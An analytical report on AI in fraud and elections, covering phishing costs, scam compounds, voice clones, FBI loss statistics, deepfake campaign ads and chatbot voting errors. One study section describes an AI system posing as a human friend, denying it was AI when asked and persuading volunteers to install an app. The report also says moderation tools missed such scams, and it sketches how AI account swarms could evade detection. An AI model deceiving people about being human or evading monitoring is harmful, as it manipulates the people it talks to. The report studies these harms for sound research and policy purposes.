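A person would need about 386 hours to write to 3,310 people at seven minutes each. At the average American wage that Heiding and colleagues use, $34.55 an hour, that labor would cost about $13,300, or $20 per extra click. At their Russian wage of $5.47, each extra click would cost about $3. An attacker would still do better to write by hand to a target worth thousands of dollars. AI makes the most difference for ordinary people, because no scammer would have spent seven minutes writing to them.

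A click is not a loss, however. After clicking, the victim usually still has to type in a password or open a file, the organisation's security has to fail, and the criminal has to turn the access into money. Neither study measured any of this. To estimate profits, Heiding and colleagues assume that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment and that each payment is worth $136. The average click is then worth:

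0.0235 × $136 ≈ $3.20

The 202 extra clicks would cost $150 and bring in about $650 from roughly five victims. But the 2.35% comes from marketing, where it is a typical share of website visitors who become customers, and nobody knows whether the rate for phishing is similar. At the lowest rate that Heiding and colleagues consider, 0.6%, the extra income would be about $165, and personalisation would barely cover its cost.

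The attacker also has to build the system. Heiding and colleagues estimate that this takes 260 hours of skilled work, worth $16,120, and calculate that an attacker on Russian wages would need about 10,200 targets to recover the cost, assuming more than half of them click. At the 10% click rate from Braunschweig, the attacker would need about 90,000 targets under the same model. A group that runs many campaigns or sells its software to others could reach that many, but an amateur with one mailing list probably could not.

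The calculation is different for a criminal who wants to break into an organisation, because one stolen login may be enough. In an office of 30 people, generic emails with a click rate of 3.9% have about a 70% chance of at least one click, assuming that people click independently. AI personalisation, which nearly triples the click rate, would raise that chance to about 96%, a real but much smaller gain for the attacker.

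### Conversation work in scam compounds

Romance-baiting needs far more labour than phishing because someone has to talk to each victim every day for weeks. Crime syndicates run much of it from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the workers are victims of human trafficking. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025 for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). Of these, 115 had done the low-level scamming, most of them after being trafficked, and 30 were more senior, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

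The workers first contact many people, for instance by pretending to have texted a wrong number. They ask about the person's job, family, hobbies and experience with investments, and they drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical. They then write to the rest every day under a false identity, following a playbook. One survivor had to pose as a successful woman in the beauty industry, because most men wouldn't ask for details about her work and would think she didn't need their money. Once the victim trusts this invented person, the worker hands the conversation to a senior colleague.

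In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% did this scripted conversation work. Gressel and colleagues consider it well suited to automation because it consists of text and follows a script. The share could differ elsewhere, although 127 of the 145 insiders described similar handovers.

The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said that ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Workers used it to translate messages, get the tone right and draft replies based on the conversation so far. This lets a worker write to a victim in natural Spanish or Arabic without knowing the language. Some compounds were also testing whether one worker could use AI to talk to several victims at once. The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and other contacts, so the 34 are not a random sample of scammers, but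 the practice is probably common because all of them reported it.

None of the insiders reported a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. For now, AI mostly makes existing workers more productive. The insiders said the main obstacle to full automation was cost, since using trafficked workers was still cheaper than paying for a model to do the whole job. Falling AI prices could change this, and so could police raids, because software doesn't need a building full of captive workers.

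### A seven-day test of trust

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI system could build trust by itself. They enrolled 32 volunteers, mostly from a university community, in what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer spent a week texting two partners on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI system running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the volunteers did not know this. The AI partner had a detailed life story and texted like a person, with delays, typing errors and quiet periods at night.

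Both partners followed a week-long plan based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversation to friendship. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment app a scammer would ask a victim to install.

The 22 people who finished the week rated the AI partner higher on a combined measure of trust (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time). The gap was clearest for emotional trust. On two other scales, reliability and trust in online communication, it was too small to rule out chance. The volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI partner. Ten people (46%) installed the app for the AI partner, and four (18%) did so for the human one.

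Volunteers still believed their AI partner was human after it made some obvious mistakes. When it forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, apologizing for being forgetful was enough to keep up the deception. One volunteer asked whether it was using AI to write its answers, and believed its claim that it was typing between work projects. This volunteer wrote "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real" after learning that the partner was an AI.

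The difference in compliance is less certain than the difference in trust. Gressel and colleagues call it significant but give no p-value. Because the same 22 people dealt with both partners, the right test is one for paired yes-or-no answers, such as McNemar's exact test. Its result depends on how many people said yes to only the AI partner and how many said yes to only the human, which the paper doesn't report. If all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI partner's, the difference is significant (p = 0.03). If even one of them turned the AI partner down, p rises to at least 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

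The requests also differed, with the human partner recommending a puzzle game and the AI partner a productivity app. The AI partner began preparing for this on the fifth day, when it mentioned helping a friend improve the app. People may find it harder to refuse a favour to someone who worked on an app than to ignore a tip about a game, so some of the gap could come from the story rather than the partner.

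Ten of the 32 people dropped out. Gressel and colleagues say they left for lack of time or interest, not because of any harm, but people also lose interest when a scam fails. Counting all ten as refusals lowers compliance considerably, to 31% for the AI partner and 13% for the human one, though the ratio between the two stays the same.

The human partners were also a weaker comparison for the AI than real scammers would have been. They were university staff who had six hours of training and did the texting as part of their normal jobs, whereas a worker in a scam compound has months of practice and faces threats for missing quotas. The trial shows that an AI system can keep up a false friendship with educated people for a week and gain at least as much trust as an ordinary person following the same plan, but not that it is better than a professional scammer. When the researchers revealed that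 one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly guessed which. Gressel and colleagues put this down to hindsight, but some volunteers may have had doubts that they ignored because they were enjoying the conversation.

Much of this conversation also looks harmless to the companies that provide the models. Gressel and colleagues ran three moderation tools on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations, and every message the tools flagged was a false alarm. One tool, Llama Guard 3, caught 98% of invented tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands, but a scammer who is building trust mostly writes kind messages. Companies can also monitor accounts in ways this test didn't cover, so they may still detect these scams.

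### Cloned voices and faces

Voice-cloning software uses a recording of someone speaking to produce new speech in the same voice, either from written text or by converting another person's speech. In one type of scam, attackers imitate a chief executive's voice to get a subordinate to transfer money. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes an energy firm that lost €220,000 to such a scam in 2019.

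A scam like this needs a clone that sounds like a particular person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played pairs of short clips to 304 listeners and asked whether they were hearing the same person. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener answered yes 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for clips of two different people with similar voices.

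In *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), 1,290 listeners took a clone for the real speaker in 59% of answers, a lower figure. The recordings came from different interviews and podcasts, and listeners recognised two real recordings of the same person only 69% of the time. In both experiments, listeners accepted a clone roughly 85% as often as a genuine recording, so the lower figure doesn't mean that clones have become worse.

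Most of these listeners didn't know the speakers. In 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener failed to identify the speaker, although all the speakers were public figures. Someone who gets a call from a supposed son or boss knows the real voice well, which might help them notice a mistake in the imitation. But people are also better at recognising a familiar voice than an unfamiliar one when it varies, so they might put a small difference down to a cold or a bad line. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

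Many scams don't need a familiar voice, since a caller who claims to be from a bank only has to sound human. Barrington and colleagues had another 300 listeners judge single clips, and they correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. Guessing would give 50%. According to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), listeners in many studies are 60% to 80% accurate, though results vary widely. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues found in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) that clones can sound as real as human voices but not more so, unlike AI-made faces, which people sometimes judge to be more human than real ones.

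The worst result comes from *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), which used the openings of scam calls. Listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing, and mistook most of the human recordings for AI. But the study had 22 listeners and only two human speakers, who read from a script, so the result may reflect those speakers' recordings more than people's hearing in general.

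Practice doesn't seem to be an easy solution. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make the listeners better at telling the voices apart. Real victims are also at a disadvantage because, unlike most of these listeners, they haven't been told that the voice might be fake. But they can ask questions, notice that a request is odd, or hang up and call the person back.

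Live video deepfakes mainly help scammers answer the objection that the victim has never seen them. Most of the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 described software that swaps faces during short video calls, so that a worker looks like the person in the profile pictures. These calls are rare, and some operators use a human stand-in instead. The interviews show that the technique is in regular use, but not how often victims detect it or how much money it brings in.

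### Taking the money

In romance-baiting, senior staff take over once the victim trusts the false friend, and all 145 insiders said that humans still handle this stage. The senior staff persuade the victim to invest in a fake site, show large profits and often allow a small withdrawal. They then push for bigger deposits, and when the victim tries to withdraw money, they invent fees or technical problems.

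The software for this was already cheap. One trafficking survivor had heard that a copy of an investment site cost just over $200. The hard part is judging how far to push someone who hesitates, and one mistake can waste weeks of work, so the syndicates trust only their most skilled people with this stage. This limits how much they can gain from automating the earlier stages. If AI doubled the number of people who trusted a false friend, the same specialists would have twice as many victims to deal with. The syndicates would then have to train more specialists or let AI ask for the money too.

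## How much fraud AI accounts for

The most often quoted figure for money lost to fraud that uses AI comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where members of the public report online crime. The center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) classes 22,364 of these complaints, with losses of $893 million, as "AI related".

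That is 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses. Investment scams accounted for most of the money, $632 million, or 7.3% of all investment scam losses. Losses from some better-known uses of AI were much smaller. Romance and similar scams with a likely link to AI cost victims about $19 million, and the FBI puts losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, at a little over $5 million.

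### What the FBI counts

The FBI applies the label to any complaint that "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", whether or not the scammer used AI. A complaint counts if the victim suspects that a voice was cloned or if the scammer was selling a fake AI trading program. *The AI Deception Machine* (Winters, 2026), written testimony to a US Senate committee, describes investment scams of the second kind, which promise that AI will trade cryptocurrency for the investor at a large profit. A scammer could make that promise without using AI at all. Investment scams account for 71% of the $893 million, so a large part of that total could come from scams that advertised AI without using it, but the FBI doesn't say how many of the complaints are of this kind.

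Press reports have often treated a mention of AI as proof that AI was used. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* calls the $632 million "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, and HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* describes the $893 million as a cost of AI. The FBI, in turn, infers too much from complaints that don't mention AI. It says many victims must not realise how far AI was involved, because total investment losses exceeded $8 billion. But the gap between total and AI-linked losses would be the same if most of those scammers had used no AI.

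### Why complaints that mention AI involve larger losses

The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that mention AI and $21,000 in all complaints. It would be easy to conclude that AI makes a scam twice as costly, but the two groups contain different crimes. Investment scams, which are among the most expensive, make up 19% of the complaints that mention AI and only 7% of all complaints. The comparison looks quite different within each type of crime:

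| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Average loss, AI mentioned | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | $15,600 | $19,500 |
| Employment | 691 | $18,200 | $14,700 |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Tech and customer support | 574 | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,100 | $123,000 |

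In romance and tech support scams, victims who mentioned AI lost less than average. The largest gap is in business email compromise, where criminals trick a company into sending them a payment. Victims who mentioned AI lost more than average in these scams, but their average covers only 135 complaints, and a few very large thefts could have raised it.

The FBI breaks down 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints that mention AI by type of crime. The average loss in these complaints was about $59,000, compared with $26,000 for all complaints in the FBI's general breakdown. If the loss in each had been the average for its type of crime, the average would still have been about $49,000, so the mix of crimes explains about 70% of the difference.

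The rest may not be an effect of AI either. Someone who has lost their savings probably writes a longer complaint than someone who has lost $200, and so has more chances to mention AI. Fake AI trading programs may also attract people with more to invest.

### AI that victims can't see

A victim may notice a strange voice or a face that moves oddly, but can't tell that a scammer used a chatbot to translate a message. Winters cites a 2025 Columbia University finding that AI writes half of all spam emails. But only 803 of the FBI's 191,561 phishing and spoofing complaints, or 0.4%, mention AI. Much spam isn't fraud, and the FBI's category also includes texts and phone calls, but a gap this wide suggests that victims don't recognize most AI-written messages.

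Romance-baiting could add far more to the total. The FBI puts losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud at $7.2 billion in 2025 and attributes most of it to crime syndicates in Southeast Asia. Insiders there described daily use of ChatGPT in interviews with Gressel and colleagues. Nobody has measured how much of the money went to teams that use ChatGPT, but if it were half, AI would have played some part in $3.6 billion of reported losses, four times the FBI's figure for all AI-related crime.

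But AI can play a part in a loss without causing it. The same syndicates stole large sums before they had chatbots, and a worker who drafts replies with ChatGPT might have got the money without it, only more slowly. Even in the Braunschweig phishing experiment, where AI raised the click rate, more than half of those who clicked would probably have clicked on a generic email too.

Winters argues from the trend instead, saying that losses have "absolutely exploded" since generative AI went on sale. But reported losses nearly tripled in the three years before ChatGPT was widely available, from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and doubled in the three years after, to $20.9 billion in 2025. ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, so something else was already driving losses up quickly. AI may still have contributed, because growth might have slowed much more without it, but we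 can't separate the two effects using the totals. The FBI's AI label can't show a trend either, since 2025 was its first year.

### What victims say when someone asks them

A survey can reach people who never complained to the FBI. For *United States of Scams* (2026), produced with the Stop Scams Alliance, the polling company Gallup asked 5,173 American adults about scams in 2025. Gallup estimates that scammers took about $68 billion from 15.1 million adults.

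To get the total, Gallup multiplied the share of adults who said they had personally been scammed, the adult population and the average amount these people lost:

0.058 × 267 million × $4,371 ≈ $68 billion

Multiplying the 15.1 million victims by the average loss Gallup features most prominently, $5,578, gives $84 billion instead. That higher average includes scams on other members of the respondent's household, which Gallup left out of the projection.

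Both averages are imprecise. Half of victims lost $500 or less, while a few lost tens of thousands, so the average depends heavily on which of those few were in the sample. Gallup gives a range of $33 billion to $114 billion for the total.

Gallup asked 472 people who reported a scam against someone in their household whether it had included any of a list of features. About 12%, or fewer than 60 people, said yes to AI or a deepfake. Respondents had to judge for themselves whether AI was involved, and Gallup warns that they may not have been able to tell. They could also have said yes if the scam only advertised AI.

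The 12% is more than five times the FBI's 2.2%. Part of the difference is probably because Gallup's direct question prompts people to think about AI, whereas someone filling in a complaint may never mention it. The FBI's complaints also include crimes such as data breaches and harassment, which Gallup didn't ask about.

The 12% is a share of the number of scams, most of which are small, so 12% of $68 billion, or about $8 billion, is not a reliable estimate of what AI scams cost Americans. AI's share of the money would be higher than 12% if it were more common in the few very large scams, and lower if it were mostly used in fake online shops.

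### The $6.3 billion estimate

A third figure comes from the Consumer Federation of America, an association of American consumer groups. The July update of its *The Scam Economy* (2026) estimates the "true" cost of AI-enabled crime in 2025 at $6.3 billion. The Federation got this figure by multiplying the FBI's $893 million by 7.1 to allow for unreported crimes.

The 7.1 comes from a 2017 Bureau of Justice Statistics survey, which found that only 14% of fraud victims had reported the crime to the authorities. At that rate, the true number of victims is about 7.1 times the reported number (1/0.14). Using this multiplier for AI losses assumes that people in 2025 report AI scams as often as people in 2017 reported fraud in general. It also assumes that the 14% of incidents reported account for 14% of the money lost, though the Consumer Federation of America acknowledged in its original March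 edition that victims may report large losses more often.

Gallup's survey suggests that victims report larger losses more often. They reported 3% of scams under $125 to the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement, compared with 20% of scams of $2,000 or more. At a 20% reporting rate, reported losses would be multiplied by 5, for an estimate of about $4.5 billion. But many of those reports went only to the Trade Commission, so the share of large losses that reach the FBI is lower than 20%, which raises the estimate. A figure in the billions is plausible, but $6.3 billion is much too precise.

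Under-reporting is also easier to correct for than victims' failure to notice that AI was used. The Federation multiplied everything by 7.1, so AI's share of losses stays at 4.3%, as in the FBI's data. With this method, one complaint about a fake AI trading program becomes 7.1 AI crimes, but a romance scam that a chatbot helped to write still counts as zero if the victim never noticed the chatbot.

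The Federation's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), also wrongly says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". The FBI attaches its AI label to complaints it has already counted under another crime, so the $6.3 billion is part of the $148 billion.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, by coincidence the same sum as the Federation's estimate. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the FBI blamed a North Korean hacking campaign. North Korea has rejected the accusation.

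The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) carries a Reuters summary of Binance's account. In June, an employee downloaded a tampered internet tool. In September, a software engineer interviewed for a job that didn't exist, had a video meeting with the supposed chief executive, and downloaded malicious code. On 20 October, the attacker used a compromised computer and an AI tool to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on Binance's cryptocurrency wallets. The thefts took place nine days later.

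The AI tool belonged to Binance. Some headlines, such as The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026), could suggest that the hackers brought it with them, although the article makes clear that it was internal. The deception Binance describes was the fake job, which criminals could arrange without AI. AI also helped to deceive the engineer if the "chief executive" was a deepfake, but not if he was an actor. The theft may not have depended on the AI tool, since hackers who already controlled a computer inside the company might have found another way to the wallets.

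None of this would matter under the FBI's definition. A complaint that described the theft and mentioned the tool would count as "AI related", and the whole $6.3 billion could go into the total. The loss from that one case would be seven times all the AI-related losses of 2025, and the next annual report would appear to show a huge increase in AI crime.

### Data that would settle the question

The simplest improvement would be for the FBI to split the label and record separately whether the criminal used AI to write, speak or show a face, whether AI was only the product on offer, and whether the AI system belonged to the victim. Publishing median losses alongside averages would also stop a few huge cases from dominating the figures.

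Even with better labels, complaints would record only the AI use that victims noticed. To find the rest, investigators would need evidence from the criminals, such as the phones, chat logs and AI accounts that police seize in raids on scam compounds. Checking a random sample of closed cases this way would show what share of fraud involved AI, and comparing the results with the victims' complaints would show how much the FBI's count misses.

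OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on accounts they have banned for misuse, including scams, but these reports can't be used to calculate the total amount of fraud involving AI. A company can see what a scammer asked its model to write, but usually not whether anyone paid. It also can't see what scammers do with other companies' models or with models they run on their own computers. If companies matched banned accounts with victims' complaints and bank records, they could at least work out how much victims lost in the cases they catch.

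Measuring how much of the loss AI causes would require comparing scammers who use it with similar scammers who don't. Scam compounds set quotas and track what each team brings in, so seized records might show whether, and by how much, income per worker rose more in teams that began using AI than in teams that had not yet started.

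## Fabricated media and false voting information in elections

Election falsehoods are harder to count than fraud because a misled voter loses no money and may never learn of the deception. Researchers mostly rely on collections of known fakes, records of campaign spending and tests of chatbots.

### Fake candidates, from a phone call to television ads

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a phone call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It told them to save their vote for November, although people who vote in a primary can also vote in the general election. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Kramer said he wanted to warn people about AI, and Phillips's campaign said it knew nothing about the call. Biden won easily as a write-in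 candidate. US regulators fined Kramer $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

The call gave Biden's supporters a false reason not to vote, rather than trying to change anyone's opinion of him. This was much like the fake voting instructions that Park and colleagues had warned about in 2023. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a video used a similar tactic, imitating a news bulletin to show the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote. Fakes like these are most dangerous just before a vote, when a correction may come too late, but neither came close to changing the result.

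Campaigns now also use AI to make ordinary attack ads. In New York's 2025 race for mayor, Andrew Cuomo was widely criticized for AI-made ads about Zohran Mamdani, who won, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. A year later, such ads were a normal campaign expense. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the $187 million total, which comes from the journalism institute Poynter, is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

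The multiple is so large because the 2024 figure was less than $50,000. AI-made ads still accounted for less than 2% of all midterm advertising spending, based on the estimate of more than $10 billion given in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026).

Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that by 11 October, researchers at Wesleyan University had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% had no notice saying so. Republican campaigns and groups were behind 81% of them. The researchers find these ads by following news reports, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer and looking out for AI visuals (Wesleyan Media Project, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). Searching for disclaimers finds labelled ads more easily than unlabelled ones, so the true share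 without a notice is probably above 70%.

Neither the $187 million nor the 70% measures deception. If a campaign uses AI instead of stock footage for a shot of two people shaking hands, the total includes the whole cost of airing the ad, even though the shot misleads nobody about anything that matters. Other ads are obvious fantasy. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* describes one from Alabama with a talking raccoon that claims to be a candidate's pet. Another, which its makers labelled as satire, shows Representative Thomas Massie in a romance with two Democratic congresswomen.

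The ads about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, are harder to judge. An ad by his opponent, Ken Paxton, shows Talarico bent over a desk, rewriting the Book of Genesis so that God is "nonbinary". After 20 seconds, a notice says that AI generated some of the video. Dale Leal writes that the ad quotes Talarico's real remarks, while Rogelberg calls the speech fabricated. Both can be right, because the ad puts his past remarks into a speech he never gave. PolitiFact describes a similar ad by the National Republican Senatorial Committee, in which a fake Talarico reads out Talarico's real posts, so viewers learn what he wrote but are misled about how he said it. By Tarsney's definition, such an ad is deceptive if it leaves voters with an opinion they would drop after seeing the original remarks in context.

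Some ads fabricate the events they show. Jasmine Crockett, who ran against Talarico in the Democratic primary, used AI to make her crowd look bigger, according to the Washington Examiner. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Republicans used AI to show opponents next to polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. Because their whole message depends on a false image, these ads seem more deceptive than a fake reading of real posts.

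Talarico was one of the most deepfaked candidates of 2026. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports his win and Republican losses up and down the ballot. But the results can't show that the ads had no effect, since Talarico might have won by more without them. To measure any effect, researchers would have to show the ads to some randomly chosen voters and not to others. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan count, told Rogelberg that an ad's false content may influence voters even if they recognise that AI made the ad.

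### Networks of accounts that pose as a crowd

AI systems can also pose as members of the public. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn of "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts. Each account keeps a stable identity and remembers its past conversations. The accounts pursue a shared goal across several platforms, vary their wording, adapt to how people respond, and need little human supervision.

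Suppose an operator wants to spread doubt about a vote count. The swarm first maps who talks to whom online and picks communities that might be receptive. Its accounts join under believable identities, use the local slang and post at irregular hours, which helps them evade the usual detection software that looks for accounts behaving too much alike. The swarm then tests many versions of its message and spreads the ones that get likes and replies. Members of the community hear the same claim from people who seem unconnected.

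That matters because people reasonably give a claim more credit when several others have reached it separately. Take a claim that is as likely to be true as false, and five strangers who are each right 60% of the time. If all five independently say it is true, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of:

(0.6 / 0.4)⁵ ≈ 7.6

The claim is now about 88% likely. But if one person runs all five accounts, they count as one opinion at most, and the claim should be no more than 60% likely. A reader who can't tell that one person runs them all will be much too confident.

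Schroeder and colleagues present the harms to democracy as conditional, and only some of the steps have happened so far:

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI writes falsehoods that readers take for human writing | Found in experiments |
| Fake accounts promote a shared message | Observed for years, with people running them |
| Fake news sites fill the web with text for AI systems to learn from | Sites observed, purpose inferred |
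| Thousands of AI accounts coordinate and adapt with little supervision | Forecast |
| A false consensus changes how people vote | Forecast |

The fake news sites belong to a pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda". It publishes the same articles on hundreds of domains that few people visit, so Schroeder and colleagues infer that the articles are mainly meant for the software that collects text for training language models. If so, their claims could later turn up in chatbots' answers.

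A Russian campaign from 2016 gives a reason to doubt the forecasts. The Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think that AI can overcome the cost and slowness of human operators, but the additional posts might only reach the same small group.

*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a more recent case with far fewer fake people. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 news stories. Small and medium-sized outlets published some of the stories. People ran the operation, so it wasn't a swarm, but it reached an audience through real publications.

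### Chatbots that give voters wrong facts

A chatbot can do the same harm as the New Hampshire call without anyone intending it, since a voter who misses a deadline because of a wrong answer still loses their vote. Most of the errors in this part are unintended, so they are honest mistakes rather than deception under Park and colleagues' definition.

In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) describe a test that The Washington Post ran in October 2026. The newspaper asked six popular chatbots to make voter guides for addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of the results. Every voter had a House race on the ballot, but 48% of the guides didn't say which congressional district the address was in. Of the rest, 22% named the wrong one, so about 41% of all the guides gave the right district.

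Which chatbot did best depends on how missing answers are counted. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were wrong for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors, but mainly because they usually didn't name a district. Leaving out the district doesn't help voters much, but it is safer than naming the wrong one, which could lead them to research candidates they can't vote for.

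Some chatbots also invented races. ChatGPT listed a Senate election in Missouri, which had none that year. Claude told a user in Wyoming "Here's what I can confirm" and then named as Senate candidates two people who were running for state offices. Most guides included a warning that they might be wrong, but it often came after hundreds of words of confident detail.

The Post traced some of the errors to voter-guide websites, many of which seem to be AI-generated. ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district because it relied on a small site with the same mistake. The site's owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", was surprised that ChatGPT had cited him. Someone could also deliberately publish false voting information on such a site, and a chatbot might repeat it. Official sources could help, but Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and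 Elections* that election offices need more money, expertise and coordination with AI companies.

Another study, which McQue (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, tested seven chatbots on questions that voters really ask. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the figures. Of the answers about how, when and where to vote, 13.9% were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% had errors that could have misled a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Its answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date one time in three, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

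Chatbots can skew voting advice as well as facts. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots the views of invented voters, each matching a particular party's positions, and asked which party each voter should choose. In 56% of cases the first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, and for one chatbot the figure was above 80%. The chatbots hardly ever recommended the centre-right CDA, even to voters who agreed with it, although it went on to win 18 of the 150 seats. This suggests that the chatbots sorted voters into left and right and then named the most prominent party on that side.

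Chatbots don't always give advice on how to vote. In a Princeton study just before the US midterms, ChatGPT recommended a vote outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions that asked for advice. But when NPR pushed five chatbots to list candidates to vote for, four did, so users who insist can apparently still get a recommendation.

### How many people ask

Estimates of how many Americans use AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending "on how you ask", according to the Princeton Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). The lower figure comes from the Pew Research Center and the higher one from a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center.

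Pew's other results may explain the difference. According to McQue, Pew found that about half of American adults use chatbots and about 42% of those users search for information with them. That means about 21% of adults use chatbots to search on any subject, so a survey that finds 40% for elections alone probably covers more than chatbots. It most likely includes the AI summaries in search engines, which 65% of Americans say they come across at least sometimes. Timing may also matter, because Pew published its figure in June, months before most people had to decide how to vote.

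The gap greatly affects the possible harm. There are about 267 million American adults. If everyone who uses AI for election information asked one question about how to vote, and 5.9% of the answers were misleading, about 1.3 million people would get a misleading answer using Pew's figure and 6.3 million using the other. Both numbers are probably too high, because many people ask only about candidates. Neither number measures how many people would act on the answer, and many would also have seen the right date in a letter or on the news.

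### The case that AI changes little

Political lies were easy to make before AI, but getting them in front of people who don't already believe them is hard. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* argues that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but not to distribute. It examined 78 known uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. Half weren't deceptive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. An impressionist, for instance, could have recorded the New Hampshire call.

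Simple edits can mislead people just as well as AI-made media. In 2019 someone slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, so that she sounded drunk, and millions of people watched it. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, studied false claims about the 2024 election and found simple fakes about seven times as often as AI-made content.

Demand also limits misinformation, because people tend to look for and share political claims that suit what they already think. Someone who is sure that the other party cheats will accept a blurry photograph as proof, while someone who supports that party may reject a perfect video. Making a fake more realistic therefore convinces few new people. Many AI political videos may not be meant to persuade. Ground News' *AI-generated political videos are more about memes and money* summarises research that found they serve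 mainly as jokes and a source of income. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs a technology policy centre at New York University, told Michigan Public (2026) that political ads usually don't change voters' minds about candidates, with or without AI.

The 2024 elections fit this view. Despite many warnings beforehand, reviews found little measurable effect from AI, and PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* examined why AI hadn't defined the American campaign. Part of its explanation is that precautions worked. For example, Meta made advertisers disclose AI in political ads, and TikTok labelled some AI-made content automatically. If the experts it quotes are right, 2024 is weaker evidence about elections without such precautions. Collections of known fakes also miss text that nobody recognises as AI-written, just as fraud complaints do.

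### Whether 2025 and 2026 change the picture

For campaign ads, the sceptics' argument is fairly convincing. The $187 million paid for distribution, so difficulty reaching an audience didn't limit these ads. But campaigns could always pay to broadcast misleading ads, and nobody has shown that the AI-made ones changed more votes. The argument could weaken if campaigns start showing different ads to different voters. Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, expects that data AI companies gathered during the midterms will help target future ads at very specific audiences.

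The evidence on fake accounts has changed less, and large swarms of accounts that run themselves are still a forecast. The Iranian operation got around the distribution problem by placing its stories in real outlets, but that doesn't show that many people read or believed them.

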